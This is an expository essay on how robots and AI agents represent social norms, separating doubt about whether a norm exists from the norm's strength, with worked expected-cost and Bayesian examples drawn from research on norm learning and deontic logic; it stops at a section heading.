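# Uncertainty About a Norm and the Strength of a Norm in Robot Representations

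## What it means for a norm to be doubtful and what it means for it to be weak

Social norms are the mostly unwritten rules of everyday conduct. People queue for coffee and keep their voices down in a library, and they expect others to do the same. Robots that work among people have to follow these rules too, so researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence have designed systems that store norms explicitly, as entries such as "in a library, talking is forbidden". Many of these systems attach a number to each entry, usually between 0 and 1.

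The number attached to a norm measures different things in different systems. In *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020), a humanoid robot called Pepper asks a person whether an action is acceptable in a given place and stores the answer as a norm with a pair of numbers that record how sure the robot is. Both numbers are 1 after a yes and 0 after a no, so one person's answer makes the robot completely sure, at least until someone else answers. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017), which describes a planner for agents that cannot fully predict the results of their actions, the number is the norm's priority and does not depend on how sure the agent is of the norm. When the agent cannot obey every norm at once, it suspends as few as it can, weighted by priority, for as short a time as possible.

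A low number next to a norm can therefore mean that the norm is doubtful or that it is weak. If the norm is doubtful, the robot may be wrong to think that people have it at all. If it is weak, people do have it, and the robot may know this, but they don't insist on it strongly.

### What counts as a norm

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and enough of them demand that one another follow it. Many people put milk in their coffee, but this is only a widespread preference because they don't demand it of each other. Lining up to order the coffee is a norm, since people expect it of each other. The definition doesn't require punishment, so a community can have this norm even if nobody there has ever had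 to scold a queue-jumper.

Other researchers also distinguish descriptive norms (what people do) from injunctive norms (what people demand), and *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) presents a system that learns both from instructions in ordinary language. Malle and colleagues count something as a norm only if people both do it and demand it.

Every norm also has a deontic category (whether an action is obligatory, forbidden or permitted) and a context, which is usually narrow. In an experiment that Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle report in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, 100 people looked at pictures of ordinary scenes, such as a library or a jogging path, and typed what one is supposed to do there. Of the seven actions that people named most often for each scene, 95% came up for that scene alone.

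Malle and colleagues set no threshold for "enough" in the definition, so a norm gradually weakens as people demand less of each other, until at some point it is no longer a norm. "Barely a norm" describes how weak a norm is, while "maybe not a norm" expresses doubt about whether it exists, though the two can sound similar. Somebody who had interviewed everyone in a town could be certain that a norm there is barely a norm. A stranger who had interviewed nobody could wonder whether the town has a very strict one.

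### Six quantities that are easy to mix up

Existence doubt is uncertainty about whether a community has a norm at all. A newcomer to a cafeteria may not know whether diners carry their own dishes back or leave them for the staff. The cafeteria has a custom whether or not the newcomer knows it, and asking a regular would settle the question.

Applicability doubt is uncertainty about whether a known norm covers the present situation. Sarathy and colleagues use the example of a library with conference rooms. A visitor may know that talking is fine in a meeting and unwelcome among the shelves, but not which rule applies in the doorway of a conference room. This kind of doubt can lead to a mistake about whether a norm exists. A learner who hears a group chatting at the checkout desk may conclude that the library permits talking, when the ban on talking doesn't cover the desk.

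A norm's strength is how much a community demands that people follow it, and so how bad a violation is. In an example from Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, talking on the phone in a train is less strongly forbidden than pushing another passenger to the ground. Paying for one's coffee is more strongly required than being polite. Someone can be sure of all these norms and still rank them by strength. English has words for different strengths, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden" and from "suggested" to "required". Speakers largely agree on their order. Dellunde and Godo (2008), in *Introducing Grades in Deontic Logics*, trace the idea to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who dealt with clashes between moral obligations by letting obligations come in degrees.

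People within a community also disagree about norms. The endorsement rate measures this disagreement as the share of people asked who say that a norm holds. When Sarathy and colleagues asked whether talking is permitted in a library, 42% of people said yes. Everyone said it is permitted in a boardroom. A robot that stores these results need not be uncertain about the library's users, because the results show that they are split. The endorsement rate does not measure how much the other 58% would mind if someone talked.

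Prevalence is the share of people who follow the norm. Most people agree that one should wash one's hands before eating, but many of them don't. Malle and colleagues expect prevalence and strength to generally rise and fall together, but they describe two cases in which one can be high while the other is low. While a community's norms are changing, people may still strictly demand behavior that fewer and fewer of them practice. And nearly everyone may follow a weak norm if following it has its own benefits.

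Prevalence is hard to separate from endorsement, even in careful work. Malle and colleagues report prevalence rates between 21% and 94% for the eight norms that people most often stated for everyday scenes. Those figures come from asking people to state norms, so they measure agreement about the norms rather than observed compliance.

Finally, a norm can be vague, meaning that its own terms lack a sharp boundary. Suppose a community forbids standing too close to a person at a cash machine. Everyone accepts and follows this norm, violations cause real offense, and a cash machine is clearly present. The words "too close" still do not settle whether standing ninety centimeters away is a violation. A better sensor would not help, because the distance is already known.

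Doubt about whether a norm exists or applies is a state of the robot, and it would disappear if the robot learned everything about the community and the place. The norm's strength, endorsement and prevalence are facts about the community, so the robot's learning would not change them. Vagueness would also remain, because it lies in the norm's wording.

### The same number for all six

Uncertainty about a norm and the strength of a norm can both range from 0 to 1. If a robot stores 0.4 next to the norm "no talking in the library", the number could represent either the robot's uncertainty about the norm or the norm's strength.

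| Quantity | What 0.4 would mean |
|---|---|
| Existence doubt | The robot gives probability 0.4 to this library having such a norm |
| Applicability doubt | The norm exists, and the robot gives probability 0.4 to its covering the spot where the robot is standing |
| Strength | The norm exists, and people's demand for silence lies 0.4 of the way from none at all to the strictest |
| Endorsement rate | 40% of the people asked say that the library forbids talking |
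| Prevalence | 40% of the library's users in fact keep silent |
| Vagueness | The robot's low murmur counts as "talking" to degree 0.4 |

A reader can't tell these apart from the number alone. A designer can try to fix the number's meaning by choosing a mathematical form for it, and three forms are common. A probability measures how confident one is that a claim is true, and the remaining confidence goes to the claim's being false. A fuzzy degree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* explains it, measures how true a vague statement is, so a person of known height may be tall to degree 0.6. A belief interval, from the theory of evidence by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, is a pair of numbers, one for how much the evidence supports a claim and one for the most support the claim could have, given the evidence against it.

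Two coins show why a pair of numbers is useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* compares a misshapen coin from an archaeological dig with a euro that extensive testing has shown to be fair. A single probability for heads is 0.5 for both, although it rests on a great deal of evidence for the euro and none for the ancient coin. With belief intervals, the euro gets 0.5 to 0.5 and the ancient coin gets 0 to 1. The interval from 0 to 1 expresses ignorance, a lack of evidence either way, which is different from having plenty of conflicting evidence.

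The same mathematical form can represent different quantities. Sarathy and colleagues put belief intervals on norms, and they explain the center of the interval in one passage as the robot's subjective certainty that the norm applies and in another as the estimated rate at which people endorse it. Their simulated learner arrived at an interval from 0.27 to 0.64 for the permission to talk in the library. If the interval measures certainty, the robot can hardly tell whether it may talk, whereas if it measures endorsement, the robot has a fair idea that somewhat under half of the people would let it. The slip is understandable because the two quantities match when the question is what one person picked at random would answer, since the right degree of confidence in a "yes" is then the endorsement rate. But a robot usually needs to determine whether the library has the norm, and for that question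 the two numbers can differ greatly.

Dellunde and Godo are more careful because they build two separate logics. In one, the number on a norm is its degree of importance. Their example is a company that gives discounts to premium customers but not on special orders. When a premium customer places a special order, the norm with the higher number takes precedence. In the other logic, the number is formally defined as the probability that an action is obligatory, which is existence doubt. But the example for this logic is a shopper with a disability who is choosing between two supermarkets. There the number is the probability that the supermarkets and their customers will comply with the rules on access and parking, which is much closer to prevalence.

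Malle and colleagues propose a scale on which 0 means forbidden, 0.5 permitted and 1 obligatory, with values in between for milder demands. They also mention a proposal to express prevalence as a confidence interval around the value on that scale. A confidence interval is an odd way to express prevalence because it ordinarily shrinks as observations accumulate, whereas the share of people who ignore a norm may stay at half no matter how long anyone watches.

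*Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* traces a long-lasting misunderstanding about fuzzy degrees in artificial intelligence to the confusion of degrees of belief with degrees of truth. For norms, this would mean confusing "I am not sure that this robot is too close" with "this robot is somewhat too close".

### Two cases with the same number

Suppose a delivery robot enters a library with a parcel. It could announce itself aloud so that the staff find it sooner. Finding it sooner would be worth 5 units on a common scale of benefits and drawbacks.

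In case A, the robot does not know whether this library has a norm against noise. It gives probability 0.4 to a strict ban, with a penalty of 10 units for violating it, and probability 0.6 to there being no norm.

In case B, the robot is certain that the library has a norm against noise and that the norm is mild. The penalty for a violation is 4 units.

The cases differ only in how doubtful it is that the norm exists and how strong the norm is. In all of them, the robot is clearly inside the library, an announcement clearly counts as noise, and the library's users agree on whatever norm they have and follow it.

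The usual single-number summary of such a situation is the expected cost, which is the probability that a norm is in force multiplied by the cost of violating it. This is 0.4 × 10 = 4 for case A and 1 × 4 = 4 for case B. In case A, the actual cost of the announcement will be either 10 units or nothing, and the robot cannot tell which, whereas in case B the robot knows beforehand that it will be 4.

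Views on how to represent norms differ on what the robot must store. A designer could let it keep the 4 and discard the numbers that produced it. The robot could also store a probability alongside a norm that either holds or does not. It could use a belief interval in place of the probability, treat the norm as a matter of degree, or record the norm's strength separately from the robot's doubts about it. The more the robot stores, the more it has to learn from people, who seldom state their norms in numbers.

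## The view that one combined number is enough

The simplest way to store a norm is as a single weight, the expected severity of violating it. In the library example, this weight is 4 for both the doubtful strict ban and the certain mild norm. The argument for storing only the weight is that the robot would act the same way in both cases, so it would have no use for the extra information. One can prove this under certain conditions.

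### Why both cases call for the same act

Let p be the probability that the norm is in force, c the cost of violating it, and b the benefit of announcing the parcel aloud, which is the same whether or not the norm exists. A silent robot gains and loses nothing. If the robot speaks, its expected gain is

p(b − c) + (1 − p)b = b − pc.

A robot that minimizes expected cost, counting benefits as negative costs, therefore speaks if b is greater than pc and stays silent if b is smaller. The probability and the cost affect this choice only through their product, which is 4 in both case A and case B, so the robot makes the same choice in both cases, whatever the value of b. With a benefit of 5, it speaks, for an expected gain of 1, and with a benefit of 3, it stays silent.

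The same holds for several norms. If speaking would also violate a norm against interrupting people, the total expected cost is p₁c₁ + p₂c₂. Expected costs add up even when the robot's doubts about the norms are connected, as they would be if it were unsure whether it had entered a library or a bookshop. The robot can therefore compare actions by adding up one weight for each norm an action would violate.

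The proof needs four conditions. The robot must be choosing a single act, or a whole plan that it will not revise. It must have no chance to ask anyone or learn anything before it acts. It must be indifferent to risk, so that a sure loss of 4 is as bad as a 40% chance of losing 10. All benefits and penalties must lie on one scale, so that the robot can add and compare them. If any of these conditions fails, the robot may have reason to act differently in the two cases.

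Not everyone accepts indifference to risk. In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) describe an agent that minimizes the total weight of the norms it violates and assumes the worst case when its beliefs leave the facts open. In their example, an emergency vehicle approaches a self-driving car from behind. A norm of weight 1 requires the car to move right, and a norm of weight 2 forbids this if a cyclist is there, but the car cannot tell whether one is. The car stays put because doing so violates the norm of weight 1, while moving right could violate the norm of weight 2. A car that minimized the expected violated weight would move right whenever the probability of a cyclist was below one half. Engesser and Ciabattoni reject a plain average over the possible situations because these need not be equally likely. This objection does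 not apply to weighting the situations by their probabilities when the robot has them.

A related result in economics is that people's choices may not show their probabilities and their utilities separately. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, describes a woman whose husband has a paralyzing illness. She gives him a 10% chance of recovering within a year, and she would value extra money more if he recovered, because she could spend it with him. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to her in that case, she would bet on his recovery exactly like someone who gave it about an 18% chance and valued money equally either way. *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (2016) quotes a similar conclusion by Hong and Wakker, that one can infer only the product of an event's weight and an outcome's utility from preferences.

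Some theorists concluded that the split between belief and value is only a convention, since every way of splitting the product predicts the same choices. Tsakas replies that people use beliefs for more than predicting choices. An investor who asks an expert about house prices wants to know what the expert believes, not whether the expert will buy a house. Similarly, a visitor might ask the robot whether the library bans noise, and the robot could not answer from the number 4 alone.

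### Weighted norms in a planner

A single weight per norm is also convenient because planning algorithms for it already exist. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz represent a norm as a positive weight and a formula in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "at all times", "at some time" and "until". The norm to keep the rooms clean becomes "at all times, the rooms are clean". For their simulated vacuum robot, this norm has a weight of 1, not talking to people while they are speaking has a weight of 5, avoiding damage to itself 200, and keeping people from injury 40,000.

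The robot's surroundings form a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. For each norm, the planner builds an automaton, a simple machine that reads the states as they occur and keeps track of whether the formula can still come out true. At every time step, the robot chooses an action and also decides, norm by norm, whether to keep the norm or suspend it. If it suspends a norm, that norm's automaton ignores the time step and the robot pays the norm's weight. The total violation cost is

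Σₜ γᵗ × (sum of the weights of the norms suspended at step t),

where γ is a discount factor, here 0.99, that makes later violations count slightly less. The planner combines the surroundings and the automata into one large decision process. It then looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the lowest expected violation cost.

In one scenario, the robot finds broken glass, and a person in the next room has a 0.125 probability of walking in at each time step. Leaving the glass for a single step would carry a penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. Vacuuming it up would damage the robot, for a penalty of 200, so the robot vacuums. In another scenario, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone and has a 0.8 probability of still talking when the robot arrives. The interruption has an expected penalty of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, and leaving the glass on the floor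 forever adds 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 for violating the cleaning norm. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot warns the person instead of vacuuming.

The probabilities here concern what the person will do, and the planner treats the robot's norms as certain. But it could handle uncertain norms without any change to the algorithm. If the norm against injury had probability 0.5, a designer could halve its weight from 40,000 to 20,000. The penalty for leaving the glass for one step would then be at least 2,501, and the robot would still vacuum.

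Kasenberg and Scheutz set the weights by hand. *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) outlines a way to learn them from behavior, by searching for the weights whose best policy comes closest to what the observed agents did. Kasenberg describes a weight as the relative importance of a norm. But if the observed agents were unsure of a norm, they would take it less seriously, and the learned weight would reflect their doubt as well as the norm's strength.

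Weights are still common in recent robotics. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) uses a logic that measures the margin by which a robot's behavior meets or misses each requirement. Weights in the formula multiply these margins, so missing a requirement by a given amount counts for more when its weight is higher. The weights express priorities and preferences, not how likely a requirement is to exist.

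### An "ought" that depends on expected value

Logicians have also built expected value into the meaning of "ought". Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, presents the Deontic Action Model Logic, which draws on Daniel Lassiter's proposal that "ought" works on a scale of expected moral value. The logic describes an agent's situation as a set of possible worlds and gives each world a number for how desirable it is. For each available action, it averages these numbers over the worlds that the agent could not rule out after taking the action:

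expected deontic value = (1/n) × (sum of the values of the n worlds).

An agent ought to perform an action under a condition if the condition holds after the action and no alternative has a higher expected deontic value.

Cignarale applies this to a well-known puzzle. Ten miners are either all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and water is about to flood both shafts. A rescuer who does not know where the miners are has enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, and blocking the wrong one saves none. If the rescuer blocks neither, the water divides between the shafts and one miner drowns. The value of a world is the number of miners who survive, so blocking either shaft has an expected value of (10 + 0)/2 = 5. Blocking neither has an expected value of (9 + 9)/2 = 9, so the rescuer ought to block neither. The rescuer knows that blocking one of the shafts would save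 one more life, but not which one.

The calculation used for doubt about a fact, the miners' location, also works for doubt about a norm. Suppose silence in the library has a value of 10. Case A has five equally likely worlds, two of which have the strict ban. Speaking has a value of 10 + 5 − 10 = 5 in those two worlds and 10 + 5 = 15 in the other three, so its expected value is (2 × 5 + 3 × 15)/5 = 11. In case B, speaking has a value of 10 + 5 − 4 = 11 in every world. The robot ought to speak in both cases, because speaking is better than silence by 1. The example needs five worlds because the logic treats all worlds as equally likely, and Cignarale leaves explicit probabilities to future work.

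### Expected choiceworthiness and the problem of a common scale

Philosophers have asked how people should act when they are unsure what morality requires. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend the rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. The choiceworthiness of an option is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to some moral theory. One multiplies it by one's credence in the theory, meaning one's degree of belief in it, and adds up the results:

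expected choiceworthiness of an option = Σ (credence in theory i) × (choiceworthiness of the option under theory i).

A simpler rule is to follow whichever theory seems most likely. Suppose someone is 51% confident in a theory on which an act is fine and 49% confident in one on which it is gravely wrong. They could instead do something that is at worst slightly wrong. The rule recommends the first act, which MacAskill and colleagues consider reckless.

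They also argue that moral doubt and factual doubt should be treated the same way. Their example is Sophie, who is sure that she should not eat an animal that is a person, but is unsure whether chickens are persons. She does not know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. They say it would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding what to eat. This supports using a single calculation for robots, since a single weight can cover both factual doubt about whether a library has a ban and a designer's moral doubt about whether a robot ought to obey a particular custom.

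The main objection is that strengths under different theories may have no common unit. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, point out that if one theory's scores are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second theory gets far too much influence. Converting the units would solve this, but the right conversion rate is often unclear. Even if a moral theory ranks every option and every gamble between options, multiplying all its scores by ten would leave the ranking unchanged. Social norms raise a similar question. People can say that shouting in a library is worse than whispering but may have no idea how much shouting is as bad as reading a stranger's mail.

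MacAskill and colleagues reply that some comparisons are easy, especially between views that differ on a single issue. Killing animals is much worse if they have rights than if they don't, and everything else in the two views can stay the same and provide a common scale. The two possibilities in Case A likewise differ over the ban on noise but agree about the value of a quick delivery and every other norm. Comparing noise with reading someone's mail is harder, but not because of doubt. A robot that must break one of two norms has to compare them even if it is certain of both, and storing probabilities separately from strengths would not help.

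For theories that have no common scale, MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance voting, which rescales each theory's scores to have the same variance before weighting them by credence. Ecoffet and Lehman adapt the method to agents that take many actions in sequence. Variance voting would work badly if a robot treated each social norm as a separate theory, because rescaling would remove the differences in strength between norms. If speaking carries a penalty of 4, silence scores 0 and speaking scores −4. These scores have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 2, so they become +1 and −1. With a penalty of 10, the rescaled scores are also +1 and −1.

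Another objection applies even with a common scale. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) criticizes expected choiceworthiness because a theory that a person hardly believes can determine what they do if it assigns high enough stakes. A robot that gave probability 0.001 to a ban on talking with a penalty of 10,000 would store a combined weight of 10. It would then stay silent in a library where almost certainly nobody minds talking. A designer could tell the robot to ignore very small probabilities, but this would work only if the robot had stored the probability separately.

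### Multiplying at the moment of choice or in advance

The proof shows that the robot needs only the product of probability and cost at the moment of choice. The claim that it can multiply the two in advance and keep only the product is much stronger, because a robot uses a stored norm for many choices, and its evidence can change between them.

Most work on expected value supports only the weaker claim. The vacuum robot's planner keeps the weight of 40,000 separate from the probability of 0.125 and multiplies them while planning. MacAskill and colleagues also keep credences separate from choiceworthiness, and they reuse the credences to calculate how much a person should pay for further moral information.

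Another of Cignarale's examples shows why it helps to keep the separate values behind a combined number. Alice, who works at a hospital, must choose between two drugs for a patient. One works nearly 100% of the time but does nothing for patients with a certain allergy. The other works 40% of the time for everyone. Alice does not know whether the patient has the allergy, so the first drug has an expected value of (100 + 0)/2 = 50, and she ought to give it. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient is allergic. If Bethany tells her, the value of the first drug drops to 0 and Alice ought to give the second. Alice can update the value because she still has the 100 and the 0. If she had kept only the 50, she could not work out the new value from learning about the allergy.

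Ecoffet and Lehman come closer to storing only the product. For theories on a common scale, they multiply each theory's scores by its credence and add the results into one reward, which an ordinary learning algorithm can maximize. The agent trains on this sum and does not need the separate numbers. The credences come from the designer or a survey and stay fixed, and Ecoffet and Lehman leave it to future research to let an agent revise them from experience. For now, a designer who changed a credence would have to recompute the reward and retrain the agent, so the designer still has to keep the separate numbers.

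## Probabilities that a yes-or-no norm is in force

A robot that separates its uncertainty about a norm from the norm's strength can assume that the norm either holds or does not, and store the probability that it holds. Case A fits this scheme because the robot gives 0.4 to a strict ban on noise and 0.6 to no norm. In case B, the robot is certain of the norm, so it would store a probability of 1 and have to record the norm's mildness somewhere else. In systems built this way, the designer usually makes a single assumption about strength for all norms.

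### Probabilities in deontic logic

For a precise version of the view, de Wit, Doder and Meyer (2023), in *Probabilistic Deontic Logics for Reasoning about Uncertain Norms*, combine a standard logic of obligation with a logic of probability. If q stands for "people are quiet", then Oq means that being quiet is obligatory. The formula

w(Oq) ≥ 0.9

means that the probability that one is obliged to be quiet is at least 0.9.

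The formula gets its meaning from a model with two layers. The inner layer is an ordinary deontic model, made up of possible worlds and links from each world to the worlds where people meet all its obligations. Oq is true at a world if people are quiet in every world it links to, and false otherwise. The outer layer is a set of states, each containing a deontic model with one world picked out. The states have probabilities that sum to 1, and the probability of Oq is the total probability of the states in which Oq is true. In one example, four states have probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The obligation to be quiet holds in the first three, so its probability is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9.

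This structure limits which combinations of probabilities a robot can assign. Every world links to at least one world, so no state can contain both an obligation to be quiet and an obligation not to be quiet. The probabilities of the two obligations therefore add up to at most 1. A robot that stored an unrelated number for each norm could assign 0.9 to both, and nothing in its memory would show that this was a mistake.

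A second logic covers what agents believe about each other's beliefs. It can express that one person is at least 90% sure that another gives the obligation a probability of at most 0.2. If a visitor talks in the library, a robot could use such a formula to represent that she has probably never heard of the rule. De Wit and colleagues believe they are the first to propose logics of this kind, although Dellunde and Godo had attached probabilities to obligations in 2008.

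Neither logic can represent how strong a norm is. Being quiet is either obligatory in a state or not, and the formula Oq is the same whether the penalty for talking is a frown or a lifetime ban. The logics also don't specify where the probabilities come from. De Wit and colleagues suggest adding conditional probabilities in future work, so that a formula could express how learning one norm makes another more certain.

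### Learning the probability from what others do

Learning systems usually get the probabilities from Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of a hypothesis when an observation is likelier under it than under its rivals. Some earlier methods for identifying norms learned only from punished violations, and others learned only from compliance. Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, use both. Their simulated agents travel through a network of nodes, where a norm might forbid a node or require one node to follow another. A newcomer watches them and compares each candidate norm with the hypothesis that there are no norms:

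new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the norm exists) / (probability of the observation if there are no norms).

The newcomer compares only two hypotheses at a time, so it never has to calculate how likely the observation is under every possible set of norms.

To calculate these probabilities, the newcomer needs to know how people behave when a norm exists. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues give the settings in a longer 2016 paper of the same title. An agent decides to comply with probability 0.99. Others notice 99% of violations and punish 99% of those they notice. At each step there is also a 1% chance that someone punishes an agent for reasons unrelated to norms.

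These settings contain an implicit assumption about the norm's strength. Under them, a punished violation multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 98, and an unpunished one divides them by about 50. If a community has a weak norm and punishes only one violation in five, then five violations, one of them punished, would lower the newcomer's odds by a factor of about 65,000. The violations themselves would lower the odds further, since the newcomer expects nearly everyone to comply with a norm. The newcomer would become almost certain that this norm does not exist.

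The method works well when its assumptions hold. In the 2015 experiments, the newcomer acted on the ten norms with the highest odds. It complied with the real norms at least 70% of the time when there were many norms and few violations, and up to 99% when there were few norms. The 2016 experiments compared the method with two earlier ones on a network of 35 nodes. When agents broke norms with probability 0.3, the newcomer complied in 67% of its own choices after observing 20 routes, and those choices covered 85% of the compliant routes. The earlier methods covered less than 1%, but the test used norms from the Bayesian method's own language.

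These experiments varied how often agents broke norms but not how reliably others punished violations, so they did not test loosely enforced norms. The newcomer also followed the highest-ranked norms even if each was less likely than there being no norms. It might therefore obey some weak norms that it thinks probably don't exist, but it would obey them exactly as it obeys the strictest norm on its list.

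### A robot that learns who owns what

A probability can also express doubt about whether a known norm applies. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, describe a system for a Baxter robot that handles other people's belongings. One rule forbids the robot to throw away an object that somebody owns. The rule either applies or does not, and the probabilities concern who owns what. If the robot is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the only person it knows of, it assigns a probability of 0.75 that the rule forbids throwing the wallet away.

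The robot can also reason backwards from a prohibition to an owner. If someone tells it not to throw the wallet away, it applies Bayes' rule:

P(owned, given forbidden) = P(forbidden, given owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden).

If the robot knows no other reason for such a prohibition, the probability that the wallet is Alexis's becomes 1 × 0.75/0.75 = 1. It would also become 1 if it had started at 0.1. But if the robot also has a rule against throwing away red things, and the wallet is red, the robot would have expected the prohibition whoever owned the wallet, so the probability would stay at 0.75.

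The rules have no probabilities of their own. The robot looks for new rules when more than 10% of the permissions and prohibitions it has received conflict with its current rules. Otherwise it trusts its current rules and revises its beliefs about owners. Tan and colleagues would have preferred to infer rules and owners together, but they had no principled way to set the starting probabilities of the rules.

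They tested rule learning in a simulation with 20 blocks, three owners and three rules. When the robot knew all the owners and received the correct permissions for every block, its learned rules classified 99.5% of actions correctly. When it received permissions for only a quarter of the blocks and ownership was uncertain, the rules classified 76.1% correctly, compared with 58.3% for assuming that everything is allowed. In another test, the robot had to throw away every block that the rules allowed. It made about 6 mistakes while learning, while a robot that never learned would have made 15.

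The strength of a norm affects the robot's decision through a threshold chosen by the user. The robot obeys a rule if the probability that it applies is above the threshold. For a robot that minimizes expected loss, the right threshold is the benefit of acting divided by the loss from a violation, so it depends on how bad the violation would be. Suppose clearing away an object is worth 1 unit. The threshold should be 0.5 for someone's empty can if wrongly discarding it would cause a loss of 2 units, and 0.01 for a wallet if its owner would lose 100 units. With a single threshold of 0.5, the robot would throw away a wallet that had a 40% chance of belonging to someone.

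### Norms that everyone shares

A newcomer can learn norms faster by assuming that everyone around it follows the same ones, because it can then combine its observations of different people. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, tested whether people reason this way. They told 200 participants about a diner who leaves a tray on the table and a pedestrian who drops paper in the street. On average, participants thought the norm less likely to exist after learning of the violation, and more likely again if a bystander objected. In a Bayesian model of these judgments, the norm either exists or does not, and it affects both what people want and what they do. The model's predictions correlated with the average judgments at 0.94 and 0.93 in the two scenarios.

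This is some evidence that people can think of norms as present or absent. But participants were asked how likely it was that a norm existed, so they had no opportunity to call it weak. Any difference in strength could appear only in their estimates of how much a norm affects behavior, which Tan and Ong found varied from person to person.

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, build the assumption of shared norms into artificial agents. The agents live in a simulated world where they eat apples, clean a river and pay each other. A norm is a function that returns 1 if an agent's behavior violates it and 0 if not. Each agent subtracts an expected cost from its ordinary reward:

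adjusted reward = reward − Σ (probability of the norm) × (cost of violating it),

where the sum covers the norms that the agent's behavior violates. This formula keeps doubt and cost apart, and so it could represent both case A and case B. The experiments don't use this freedom. Violating any prohibition costs 1, which is also the reward for eating an apple, and observation never changes the cost. Moreover, the cost measures how motivated the agent is to comply, not how much the community demands it.

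In practice the agents do not calculate the sum, because there are too many possible sets of norms. In some experiments they comply with a norm once its probability reaches 0.95, so they ignore one with probability 0.94 however bad a violation would be. In others they draw a set of norms at random, weighted by probability, and follow it for a while before drawing again.

The assumed cost also affects what an agent learns. The agent expects others to choose actions with a probability proportional to e raised to the action's value. With a cost of 1, an action that breaks a norm is about 0.37 times as likely as an otherwise equally good action that doesn't. With a cost of 3, it would be 0.05 times as likely, so each violation would be much stronger evidence that the norm does not exist.

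In the main learning experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. It considered 68 candidate norms and gave each a starting probability of 0.05. After 300 time steps it had accepted 83% of the real norms on average, while earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. Some of the others overlapped with real norms, and some described situations that the agents avoided for other reasons.

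The newcomer had trouble learning one real norm, which required farmers to pay the agents who cleaned the river. Farmers had to run after these agents to pay them, so they often failed to pay in time. After 300 steps, the newcomer's average confidence in this norm was only 0.4. Oldenburg and Tan explain that the newcomer often took the norm to be absent when it was merely hard to satisfy.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the newest test of norm learning, also treats a norm as either in force or not. It places language models in simulated cafes and shops, each with one of 50 invented norms. Every violation brings an immediate public sanction, with the same penalty for all norms. The model writes down what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is, as a score. The best model, Claude Opus 5, later completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of episodes, compared with 88%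 for the best human performances. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 44.0% to 90.7% when it was told the norm, so most of the difficulty lies in learning the norm.

The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations and hardly at all when they saw others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrongly believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It kept this belief while other agents broke the supposed norm 173 times without a sanction, and dropped it only when it was sanctioned for a move of its own. A Bayesian learner would have dropped the belief much earlier. Li and colleagues did not test whether a model can recognize a weak norm, because their benchmark contains none.

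### Ten visitors in a library

A small calculation shows what goes wrong when a learner has no hypothesis for a weak norm. Suppose a robot watches ten library visitors, and seven are silent. It considers two hypotheses, a strict norm of silence and no norm. Under the strict norm, each visitor is silent with probability 0.95. Without a norm, the probability is 0.5, since many visitors have nobody to talk to.

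If the robot starts with equal probabilities, the odds of the strict norm are 1 to 1. Each silent visitor multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and each talker multiplies them by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. After seven silent visitors and three talkers, the odds are 1.9⁷ × 0.1³, or about 0.09. The probability of the strict norm is therefore 0.09/1.09, or about 0.08, and the robot concludes that the library very probably has no norm.

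A third hypothesis is a weak norm under which each visitor is silent with probability 0.7. All three hypotheses start with equal probabilities. The third column of the table shows the probability that these ten visitors would behave as they did.

| Hypothesis | Chance that a visitor is silent | Probability of what the robot saw | Result with two hypotheses | Result with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
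| Strict norm | 0.95 | 0.95⁷ × 0.05³ ≈ 0.0001 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Weak norm | 0.7 | 0.7⁷ × 0.3³ ≈ 0.0022 | not considered | 0.68 |
| No norm | 0.5 | 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.0010 | 0.92 | 0.30 |

The probability that the library has some norm rises from 0.08 to 0.70, although the robot has seen nothing new. Part of the rise comes from the starting probabilities, because two of the three hypotheses now include a norm. If the robot instead gave half of the starting probability to no norm and a quarter to each of the other two hypotheses, the probability would still rise to about 0.54.

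More evidence would not help the robot with two hypotheses. If it watched 100 visitors and 70 were silent, it would put the odds against a norm at about 30 billion to 1. A silence rate of 70% is closer to the rate it expects without a norm than under a strict one, so each further visitor would, on average, raise the probability it assigns to there being no norm. From the same observations, the robot with three hypotheses would favor the weak norm over no norm by about 3,700 to 1.

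### Strength as one more hypothesis

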